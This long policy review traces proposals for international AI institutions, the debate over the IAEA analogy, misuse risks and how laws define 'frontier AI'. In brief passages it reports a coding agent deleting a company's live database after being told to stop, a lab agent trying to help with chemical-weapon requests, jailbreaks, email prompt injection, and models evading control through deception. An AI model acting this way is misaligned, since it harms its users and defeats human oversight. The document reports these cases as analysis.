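The Commission on Frontier AI is the clearest case of an older proposal given a new name. Ho and colleagues cite a 2018 article that called for an intergovernmental panel on AI. Kemp and others also proposed such a panel, and their version had anticipated the problem of keeping pace with AI.

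The AI Safety Project made more changes to an older design, Slusallek's "CERN for AI", which was an open collaboration to speed up the development and use of AI. Ho and colleagues kept the large shared laboratory but narrowed its purpose to making AI safe, and they restricted the flow of information because the models could be stolen or misused. The project's researchers would also depend on contracts with private companies, a difficulty that particle physicists at CERN do not have. The safety mission had a partial precedent in Neufville and Baum's suggestion of a research clearinghouse to remedy underinvestment in AI safety and ethics.

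The Geotechnology Stability Board has the weakest match among the older designs. Its closest counterpart is an observatory that studies coming technologies, whereas the board can block an upload. Trager's IAIO has the same name as Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organisation in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) but uses a different method. It certifies jurisdictions and makes trade depend on the result, which no other proposal in the review does. Aviation had used that method for decades, but applying it to AI counts as a new idea if no one had done so before.

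Some of this resemblance arises because the review groups proposals by broad function, which puts a vaguely described panel in the same category as a precisely described one. Even so, the same forms recur so often that the novelty of the 2023 proposals must lie mainly in what the institutions would regulate and by what instrument.

Chesterman's agency could not have determined whether GPT-4 fell under its rules, whereas an official applying a compute threshold would have needed only the amount of compute used in training, not a theory of what makes AI uncontrollable. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts that amount at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the 10^24 threshold that Trager and colleagues used as their example. Under their scheme, OpenAI would have needed a licence from an American regulator. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested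 the same 10^24 threshold for MAGIC, and their rules would have made the training run illegal.

Some 2023 proposals were less precise. OpenAI gave no figure for its threshold, and Ho and colleagues treated the choice of systems to cover as an unsolved problem. The review found most proposals vague about the specific features an institution would need.

### The dispute over the IAEA comparison

The comparison with the IAEA attracted many critics, and Belfield's paper, which became public in July 2025, is among the fullest replies. Belfield accepts the objection that finished models are software, with no material for inspectors to weigh, but argues that training them depends heavily on physical resources. If past trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 will use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's and about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps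 in making AI chips also have only one to three suppliers, whereas each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

This answer is good for the largest training runs but weakens with time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to produce would cost about $1 million four years later, and a developer could produce it in a data centre that no inspector monitors. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the agency depends on continued scaling, and that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would undermine it.

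Kaushik and Korda made a related complaint that regulating AI indiscriminately would be like regulating the concept of nuclear fission. This complaint applies to some of the older designs, which covered AI in general, but much less to an agency that covers only the few training runs above a threshold.

Critics also doubted that states would agree to such an agency. In 1957 the major powers could see what nuclear weapons did, while scientists still disagree about the dangers of AI. Drexel and Depp thought that even a technically workable inspection regime would be prohibitively difficult to negotiate. Belfield replied that the leading states already saw frontier AI as a national security problem, and that tests of new models would supply the missing evidence of its dangers. Test results may persuade scientists, but governments can change course for other reasons. Belfield's paper, written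 in September 2024, built on the US executive order, which Trump rescinded four months later.

Trager and colleagues raised probably the most serious difficulty, which is that an AI agency would need to inspect the leading AI states themselves, above all the United States and China. Their companies have the most to lose if an inspector leaks a technique. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), by contrast, the IAEA checks the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers have a common interest in these inspections because they stop other states from acquiring the weapons. If an AI agency on the IAEA model found a violation, it would refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

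Belfield would begin with less intrusive methods, such as sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing else about its work. Inspections would come last, after governments had harmonised their tests and compared companies' published promises with their conduct. To give states a reason to join, Belfield adds a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips. This closely resembles Trager's export ban, and Belfield describes the difference between inspecting projects and certifying jurisdictions as a matter of degree. Belfield does not explain why the United States, which controls much of the chip supply, would submit to inspection itself.

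The IAEA's record is also disputed. Watson called it a model that had "already failed", and other critics pointed out that it took forty years to acquire its stronger powers. Belfield notes that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to it and considers gradual growth a strength. But wide membership is little evidence that inspections work, and AI developers are unlikely to wait forty years. Howard opposed centralised control even if it could work, because it would entrench today's leading laboratories and favour anyone willing to steal their models.

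### What governments have built since

Governments have acted mainly on the least intrusive idea, scientific assessment. The report they commissioned at Bletchley Park became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had co-written the proposal for the Commission on Frontier AI.

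The report does part of the Commission's job without being an intergovernmental organisation. About a hundred experts contribute to it. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what it says, whereas IPCC member states approve the key summaries line by line. This lets the writers publish roughly once a year, with shorter updates in between, but no government is bound even to accept the findings. The arrangement resembles the small, informal panel that Ho and colleagues thought might work better than their own Commission.

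The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is closer to the proposals of 2018. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with forty members who serve in a personal capacity and report every year. It covers the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI in general, without the Commission's focus on frontier models. Its summary reports, like the IPCC's, are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Unlike the IPCC, whose members are governments, the panel is made up of individual experts. The politicisation that Ho and colleagues had feared came early, when the United States voted against the appointment of the members in February 2026.

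*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicted that several institutions would emerge instead of one, and the two scientific bodies with overlapping tasks fit that prediction. The more ambitious designs have made less progress. Private companies still train the most capable models in competition with each other, which MAGIC was supposed to end. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* uses Ho and colleagues' four models. It advises the UN against founding a laboratory like CERN and describes technical standards and ethics, where the UN has experience, as more promising.

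Trager's proposed certificates do not exist either. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes a milder system in which accredited private assessors would certify AI products and other countries would recognise the certification. International networks for accrediting such assessors already serve other industries, but in January 2026 they did not yet cover AI.

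## From the danger of a future superintelligence to the misuse of present models

Many designs from 2018 and 2023 had the same form but addressed different dangers. In the older framing, an international AI institution exists to prevent or control a single future event, the arrival of AGI or superintelligence. It succeeds if the event never happens, or happens under conditions its members have agreed on. In the newer framing, the institution manages harms that people could cause with current or next-generation general-purpose models. This work has no end point, so the institution resembles an aviation regulator, whose success depends on how often accidents happen and how bad they are.

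*Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) set out the reasoning behind the older framing. A fast takeoff is a rapid jump in AI abilities to far beyond human level. If every AI project carries some risk of a takeoff that destroys humanity, the chance of survival shrinks exponentially until something ends the dangerous period. For example, if each project independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of surviving 100 projects would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Making each project safer would slow the decline but not stop it.

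This reasoning favours a monopoly or a ban, because either would stop the number of risky projects from growing. It applies less well to misuse, because a society can recover from a wave of AI-assisted fraud and improve its rules afterwards, although it might not recover from an engineered pandemic.

### The dangers named in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* gives four examples of capabilities dangerous enough to justify special rules. A model might let a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons. It might produce highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, enable catastrophic cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. In the first three, a person uses the model to do harm. The fourth is an older worry about AGI, applied here to general-purpose models. The US executive order of October 2023 contained a similar list, covering weapons of mass destruction,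 cyberattacks and the evasion of human control.

The paper's 24 authors did not think that models already in use posed severe risks of this kind, but they wanted regulators to assume that the next generation could. They also argued that misuse might spread quickly, because many more people could afford to run one of the most advanced models than to train one, which cost tens of millions of dollars. Developers could also lose control of copies. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

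Ho and colleagues cited misuse as a reason for international institutions, naming dangerous chemicals, synthetic biology, cyberweapons and disinformation. They also argued that accidents would become more serious as people relied on AI for more important tasks. Someone in one country can use a model from another to cause harm in a third, so a government cannot protect its population just by regulating its own developers. Ho and colleagues also kept a version of the older worry about a race between states, since they expected AI's geopolitical benefits to discourage governments from regulating it properly.

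### Two experiments in chemistry

*Frontier AI Regulation* supported its warning about chemical weapons with two experiments. The first began in 2020, when a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a private American company, to discuss how people might misuse drug-discovery software. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues published the results in 2022. As Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes, the company normally used toxicity data to avoid dangerous side effects, but for this experiment it looked for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new substances predicted to be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. The researchers did not make or test any of them.

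Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought that regulation based on this experiment could be premature, since past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Her objection is strong because someone would still have to make and use a weapon, and the experiment covered neither step. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, concludes more narrowly that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such software, but not that the particular molecules were toxic.

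The experiment is even weaker evidence about chatbots, because the software was not a language model. *Frontier AI Regulation* uses the experiment as one of its two pieces of evidence on chemical weapons, but it excludes narrow systems of this kind from its definition of frontier AI and suggests separate rules for them.

The second experiment did use language models. In *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) built an agent, a system that plans and carries out a task in several steps with little human help. They connected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals, a tool for running code and a laboratory robot. The agent planned two well-known types of chemical reaction, corrected a mistake in its instructions after consulting a manual, and obtained the intended products. The paper is dated 11 April 2023,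 four weeks after GPT-4's release.

Boiko and colleagues also tested how the agent responded to requests involving illegal drugs and known chemical weapons, without carrying out any of its plans. In 4 of 11 cases, the agent proposed a method and tried to find out how to proceed. It refused the other seven, five of them only after searching the web. Boiko and colleagues warned that users could get round some refusals by disguising their requests, and that the agent would be worse at recognising dangerous compounds that were not already known.

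Eleven requests are too few to estimate the refusal rate reliably. The test also had no comparison group working with a search engine or a textbook, so it could not measure how much the agent added. It did show that a general-purpose model, a month after its release, would sometimes try to help with a dangerous request.

### Earlier work on misuse

Researchers had studied the misuse of AI for years before ChatGPT. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and largely left human-level AI aside. That five-year period ended a few weeks before GPT-4's release. Their examples included automated phishing, attacks by swarms of small drones, and propaganda aimed at individuals. They wanted researchers to explore measures including risk assessments before publication, licensed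 access to sensitive systems, and monitoring of the resources needed for AI.

Several of the report's 26 authors later worked on the 2023 proposals. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, Brundage and Allan Dafoe to *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, and Dario Amodei to the call for an international panel on AI safety. Another author, Roman Yampolskiy, worked within both framings at once. In February 2018, the month the report appeared, he also published his plan for a UN agency to build the world's only AGI.

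That plan also addressed misuse. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy worried about "rogue actors" and asked readers to imagine hackers releasing an AGI instead of WannaCry, malicious software that had recently disrupted computers around the world. This danger still depended on someone building AGI first, whereas Brundage and colleagues were concerned with phishing messages that criminals could soon automate.

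Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the prevailing division of AI risks into misuse and accidents left out a third kind, which they called structural. AI can change people's incentives in ways that lead to harm even if nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. For example, AI that helped one country find another's hidden nuclear weapons could put both under pressure to strike first in a crisis.

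Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian although it had detected her in time for emergency braking. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an overly sensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought such pressures were harder to correct internationally, where no one has authority over the competing states.

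Their categories have lasted. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by experts from China and elsewhere, notes that the *International AI Safety Report* groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which correspond roughly to misuse, accidents and structure.

The idea behind the newer framing therefore predates 2023, but its use in designs for international institutions was probably new. None of the four main recommendations in the 2018 report called for an international body. Chesterman's agency came closest to a precedent, but it was not designed around general-purpose models that anyone could misuse. Biological and chemical weapons also became more prominent. They come first in the list in *Frontier AI Regulation*, while the summary of the 2018 report does not mention them.

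### Superintelligence stayed in the debate

The older framing remained influential throughout 2023. In May, OpenAI's leaders published a statement on superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published one warning of "the risk of extinction from AI". Hundreds of industry leaders signed the second statement, according to an essay in Scientific American. Brauner and Chan (2023) point out in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that more than a hundred professors of AI signed it too.

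*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) contains a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, modeled partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It responds to the attempt by a few companies to build systems that outperform human reasoning.

Similar proposals have continued to appear. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of training, ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and track AI chips to check compliance. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on another plan for a verified slowdown by the two countries, which would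 spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

These plans address the old fear of superintelligence with newer tools. Scher and colleagues, for example, set their limits in FLOP, a measure that the early designs lacked. A compute threshold suits either framing, because it can identify models that need testing for misuse or training runs that nobody may start. The change in 2023 was therefore one of emphasis, clearest in the papers that proposed standards and regulators. The most drastic plans, such as MAGIC and the compute cap, were still meant to prevent an uncontrolled superintelligence.

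### The dispute over present harms

Both framings concerned dangers that had mostly not happened yet, and critics thought they drew attention away from people AI was already harming. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared the warnings about AGI to science fiction and asked readers to concentrate on present problems. The Scientific American essay listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care among these problems.

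*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (31 May 2023) questioned whether the people who signed the extinction statement meant it. It argued that if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should immediately shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

In June 2023 an editorial in Nature argued that talk of doomsday was itself harmful. It said that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also said that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

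The first reason applies mainly to the older framing. A government may want a superintelligence for itself, but it has less reason to want a chatbot that helps amateurs make weapons. The second reason applies to both framings, since staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped write the two main papers of July 2023.

*Frontier AI Regulation* replied to the general complaint. It called for urgent action on the risks of current systems and presented its own proposals as an addition, aimed at a small group of expensive models. Developers could also apply some of the proposed standards, such as scrutiny by outside experts, to existing models. The paper admitted that rules based on companies' expertise might favour those companies, and recommended consulting academics and civil society in detail before adopting any of the proposals. This partly answers Nature's second point, but leaves open whether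 legislators with limited time would deal with both sets of risks or only the more dramatic one.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, defended attention to extinction more directly. They argued that people can worry about two things at once, and that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They used commercial aviation as a rough comparison. It has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or around one accident per ten million flights, and they held that an acceptable risk of extinction from AI should be lower than that. This standard is demanding, but nobody could calculate the actual risk from AI to compare with it.

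Price and Connelly also gave an example that makes the division between present and future harms seem too simple. Bad actors might use large language models to develop weapons of mass destruction, a near-term threat that only people following the latest advances would notice. The misuse framing covers many such cases, in which the technology exists and serious harm may be near.

### Evidence on misuse since 2023

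The fears about deception have proved partly right. The World Internet Conference report finds that misuse and crime, false information, and failures in critical systems have already caused considerable harm. Since April 2025, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI to imitate the voices of senior officials and gain access to accounts, information or money. Before Ireland's presidential election that year, a fake video made it appear that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform removed it after complaints, and Connolly won. These cases confirm that the tools are in use, but *Frontier AI Regulation* warned of more powerful disinformation, tailored to each person and produced with almost no effort.

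Considerable evidence also supports the fear of cyberattack. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that criminals and state-linked attackers were actively using general-purpose AI. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can also use this ability to find and repair flaws, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had acknowledged that defence might gain more than attack. Which side gains more depends partly on how quickly defenders can make repairs.

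The evidence on biological weapons concerns what models can do more than what anyone has done with them. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which one model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it, so the test does not prove that a novice would succeed. But the companies' precautions mark a change from July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* found no severe risk in the models then in use.

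Some concerns involve systems outside the usual definition of frontier AI. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* examines models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, instead of ordinary text. Researchers have used them to design working proteins that do not exist in nature and to produce new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The same methods might help someone make a human virus more dangerous, and they can replace some of the trial and error that laboratory work once required. *Frontier AI Regulation* excluded narrow systems, including Urbina's software. These concerns are about possible misuse, not reported attacks, but they suggest that the exclusion left a gap in an arrangement meant to prevent biological and chemical weapons.

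This evidence supports some of the 2023 fears more than others. Fraud, impersonation and AI-assisted hacking are happening. The biological danger looks more plausible than it did in 2023, but none of these sources describes a biological or chemical attack that a model made possible.

### Loss of control in official texts

Loss of control became more prominent again in 2026, although it had never disappeared from official texts. The US executive order of 2023 had covered models that could evade human control, and the Bletchley Declaration had mentioned unintended problems of control as well as deliberate misuse. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, a report commissioned by the US State Department warned that loss of control could threaten humanity with extinction.

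The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also covers the subject. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026, which does not represent any government's position, lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems among the main catastrophic risks, together with deception and self-replication. It finds that the conditions that might trigger such a catastrophe are still poorly understood. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release and making sure people can still take over a system or shut it down.

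Agents have made the concern about losing control of AI more practical than it was in 2018. In July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to stop changing the code. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2026, includes a framework specifically for the risks of agents. The early designs expected any loss of control to come when AGI arrived. An agent can get out of control on a much smaller scale, and a regulator can investigate the failure and change the rules before a more capable agent is deployed.

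## Frontier AI as a legal and diplomatic category

Special rules for dangerous models have to define which models they cover. In 2023 researchers, companies and governments agreed on the name "frontier AI" but not on its meaning. Some used it for models that might be dangerous, others for the best models at the time. Both definitions then covered the next releases from the same few companies, so the disagreement hardly mattered for a joint declaration. It matters more for a law, which also has to deal with older models, smaller ones and copies.

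### From frontier research to frontier models

Americans have long used "frontier" for the leading edge of technology. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post that traces the phrase, gives an example from 1955 about guided missiles. "Frontier AI" began to appear in the news around 2018, often in reports from or about China. On 12 March 2018, China Daily reported science minister Wan Gang's plan to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". On 9 April, CIO Magazine wrote that China was ahead in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The earliest academic articles in the blog post's search are two from 2019 by Chinese researchers, one about medicine and one about finance.

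These texts used the word "frontier" to praise research or techniques in general. None used it for a class of models or as a warning. The search covered one news database and one academic database, so earlier examples may exist.

Frontier AI as a class of models dates from spring 2023. In May, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave what they called a loose definition of the frontier in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave a different definition on 6 July. On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The British government had announced £100 million in April for its Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. The Bletchley Declaration brought the term into diplomacy on 1 November.

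Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained before the summit that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" and that the government had let the industry set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, replied that the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, most of whose authors worked outside OpenAI. The May paper is earlier still, and of its 21 authors, ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Stilgoe was therefore probably wrong that OpenAI coined the term, but right that people employed by AI companies did much to shape the category.

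### Dangerous models or leading models

*Frontier AI Regulation* defines frontier models as "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities" that would put public safety at severe risk. The word "could" matters because many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The paper acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use. It also notes that some of its authors wanted instead to define the frontier by new and broad capabilities, so that nobody would have to judge a model's danger before deciding whether the rules applied.

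In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues defined frontier models by comparison with existing ones. A frontier model must be "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and must differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The first condition matters because more capable models give people more opportunities to cause harm, and the second because researchers understand unfamiliar models less well. Calculating the average would involve many judgements about which tests to include and how to weight them.

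The Frontier Model Forum set a higher bar, counting only models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every model already in use. The Bletchley Declaration avoided that problem by using "match or exceed". It covered general-purpose models at that level and, unlike the July paper, some narrow AI that could cause harm. Governments and companies kept "match or exceed" at the Seoul summit in May 2024 but left out narrow AI. A later version of *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) adopted the Seoul wording.

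The British government's renamed taskforce had used the definition based on danger, so the government had changed definitions within two months. A relative definition suited a summit better because countries could agree that some models were the most advanced without agreeing how dangerous they were.

Several related terms are easy to confuse with frontier AI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which collected 101 definitions of 69 terms, found that people often use the newer terms interchangeably. For example, *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) treats "frontier models" and "general-purpose AI systems" as the same thing. The table distinguishes these terms by what qualifies a system and whether a system can later stop qualifying.

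| Term | What qualifies a system | Can it stop qualifying? |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Broad training data and adaptability to many tasks | No |
| General-purpose AI | Ability to do a wide range of tasks | No |
| AGI | Human-level performance or better across a wide range of cognitive tasks | No, if the human standard stays fixed |
| Transformative AI | An effect on society as large as that of the industrial revolution | No |
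| Frontier AI, defined by danger | Being a foundation model that could pose severe risks | Yes, if tests clear it or society's defences improve |
| Frontier AI, defined by rank | Matching or exceeding the most advanced models | Yes, when better models appear |

The term "general-purpose AI" sets the lowest bar for ability. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 forum post for people who advise governments, notes that it covers both GPT-4 and a hypothetical AGI. *Frontier AI Regulation* avoided the term because European legislators were already using it for a wider class of systems. Transformative AI is defined by how much it changes society, so many narrow systems could together qualify, but a regulator might only be able to confirm this after the change had happened.

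### Four hard cases

A poorly worded rule can fail to achieve its purpose. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which prohibits placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a system that would send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. Four kinds of model are similar test cases for the definitions of frontier AI.

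Neither main definition covers a narrow model that designs toxins, however dangerous it is, because it can do only one kind of task. *Frontier AI Regulation* defends the exclusion by arguing that someone who builds such a model intends or at least foresees the harm. Existing laws should therefore already apply, and a court can hold that developer liable more easily than one whose general-purpose model turned out to have a dangerous skill. This reasoning fits a toxin generator better than drug-discovery software, whose makers have a legitimate purpose. A general-purpose model that someone could adapt to design toxins does count as frontier AI under the paper's definition.

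In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), this can give the student new patterns of reasoning and make it much cheaper to run than the teacher. If the student keeps a dangerous ability, the danger-based definition covers it, but the "match or exceed" definition excludes it as soon as it falls slightly short of the leading models overall, even if it is just as good at the dangerous task. Small size alone does not exclude a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models, and its examples include Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3.

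The relative definition works worst for a model that was last year's best and is now free to download. The model stops counting as frontier AI when a better one appears, although its abilities have not changed and many more people can now use it without supervision. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns of this gap and notes that some scholars prefer the term "highly capable foundation models" for that reason. A danger-based definition would keep the model in the category until society could defend itself against what the model can do.

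A leading model that tests show to be harmless falls outside the danger-based category but stays in the relative one. Because the danger-based definition can only be applied after testing, a regulator that relied on it alone would need another way to decide which models to test. An appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests combining the two definitions, so that rules apply only to models more capable than the best one already shown to be safe. The regulated group would shrink as regulators cleared more models. However, it is difficult to establish that a new model is weaker than a cleared one, because it may have used less compute and data but a better algorithm, and the information needed to judge this is often secret.

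The relative definition is therefore better for choosing which models to test, and the danger-based definition is better for deciding which to restrict. Confusion arises mainly when one definition has to serve both purposes.

### Why such models might need their own rules

Many AI rules depend on where a system is used, and are strict for medicine or policing but lenient for a general chatbot. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that such rules are not enough for frontier models. It bases this argument on the unpredictability of new abilities and on two other problems, which it calls deployment safety and proliferation.

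The deployment safety problem is that safeguards on a released model can fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. For example, an email might look innocent to its recipient but contain instructions for the recipient's AI assistant to send out private data.

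Even a perfectly obedient model would be hard to make safe, because whether an output does harm often depends on things its developer cannot see. A company may use a model to write internal announcements, and a propagandist may use the same capability to write disinformation. Restrictions tight enough to stop the propagandist will also hinder the company. Rules for particular sectors do not solve this either, because an inspector can visit a hospital or a power station but not a criminal who uses an ordinary chatbot at home.

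The proliferation problem is that a model, or its abilities, may spread beyond the developer's control. The developer's own filters and monitoring then no longer protect anyone. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives five examples:

| Original model | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces | NVIDIA published the model, and fake social media accounts later used its faces | Immediate on publication |
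| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Users posted the restricted weights on several websites | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers adapted LLaMA to imitate it, for under $600, and called the result Alpaca | About 3 months |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind developed Gopher, which did better on many tests | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | Researchers published a similarly capable model, OpenFold | About 2 years |

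These times measure different things. LLaMA is the only case in which the public obtained a model its developer had meant to restrict. NVIDIA published StyleGAN deliberately, and with Gopher, GPT-3's abilities reached another well-funded laboratory, not criminals. OpenFold probably benefited biology. The paper warns that the examples are not necessarily typical, but they show several ways that abilities spread, most of them hard to reverse. The Stanford team took Alpaca offline because of its cost and concerns about safety, but the code for reproducing it stayed public.

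Models can also be stolen before release, so *Frontier AI Regulation* concludes that rules should apply during development as well as at release and afterwards. It calls open publication of models an important public good, but suggests holding back potentially dangerous ones, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has repaired it. The comparison is imperfect because a software company can usually repair a flaw and end the secrecy, whereas nobody knows when, or whether, a dangerous model will become safe to publish.

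### Objections to the term

In *The harms of terminology* (2024), Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh urged people to reject the term "frontier AI". Ravindran and colleagues summarise how critics see the term. They consider it hype, say it refers to something hypothetical, and argue that its emphasis on "existential risk" draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Critics of the extinction warnings had also complained of this distraction in 2023.

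The word "frontier" also has troublesome associations. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* reports that one person connected it with American expansion and colonialism. The post adds that using the term may make people seem sympathetic to the industry, which had adopted it. In Washington, however, the word has a good reputation; John F. Kennedy called his programme the "New Frontier".

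The objection that frontier AI is hypothetical was strong against the July 2023 definition, since the paper did not treat any model then in use as dangerous enough to qualify. It is much weaker against the relative definition, because some models are always the most advanced. Later evidence of AI-assisted hacking has weakened it further.

The complaint about distraction does not depend on the definition. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* replies to the general objection, though not to Helfrich in particular. It defends thinking ahead about frontier systems as long as people are modest about their predictions and limit them to futures they can reasonably understand from today's technology and society. This defense would apply more readily to studying whether the next model could help hackers than to detailed forecasts of a superintelligence.

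Legislators can also deal with both sets of problems. The EU's AI Act has rules for AI in policing and recruitment as well as for the most capable general-purpose models. A two-day summit can cover fewer subjects, and at Bletchley the choice of frontier AI largely determined what ministers discussed. Stilgoe and others took policing, workers' rights and climate impacts to a separate event. The criticism of the term is therefore more convincing when applied to the summit than to the later laws.

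### What became of the category in law

The US executive order of October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation model", borrowing "dual-use" from export controls on goods with both civil and military uses. The order's definition resembled the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The order covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, evidently because the drafters accepted that safeguards can fail.

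The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead refers to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Despite the name, a model qualifies largely on relative capability, by matching or exceeding the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that models above a compute threshold meet this test, but a provider can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate other models. The Act's systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so they are broader than the public safety risks in the July 2023 paper.

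California uses the simplest definition. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which advised basing a legal threshold on the purpose of the rule. The state then passed SB 53, in force since January 2026, which defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The law addresses danger separately from this definition, by requiring large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois were considering frontier AI bills when the California report appeared, and both now have laws that take effect at the start of 2027.

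The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 takes the opposite approach. It defines frontier AI by capability and explicitly avoids fixed thresholds for parameters or compute. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had asked in 2023 where the term came from, led the programme behind the report with Zeng Yi of Renmin University, and staff of Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed. The definition includes models that lead in specialised fields, as well as agents and robots built on frontier models. Whether a system qualifies also depends on its tools and permissions, so a model might become frontier AI when someone connects it to laboratory equipment, without further training.

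The hard cases show how far these definitions differ:

| Definition | Narrow toxin model | Small distilled model | Last year's best, downloadable | Leading model shown harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order (rescinded) | Out | Out if it has too few parameters | In while it could pose a serious risk | Out, though developers had to report large training runs |
| EU AI Act | Out | In if it matches the leaders or the Commission designates it | May no longer match the leaders, but the compute presumption can still apply | Presumed in above the threshold; the provider can object |
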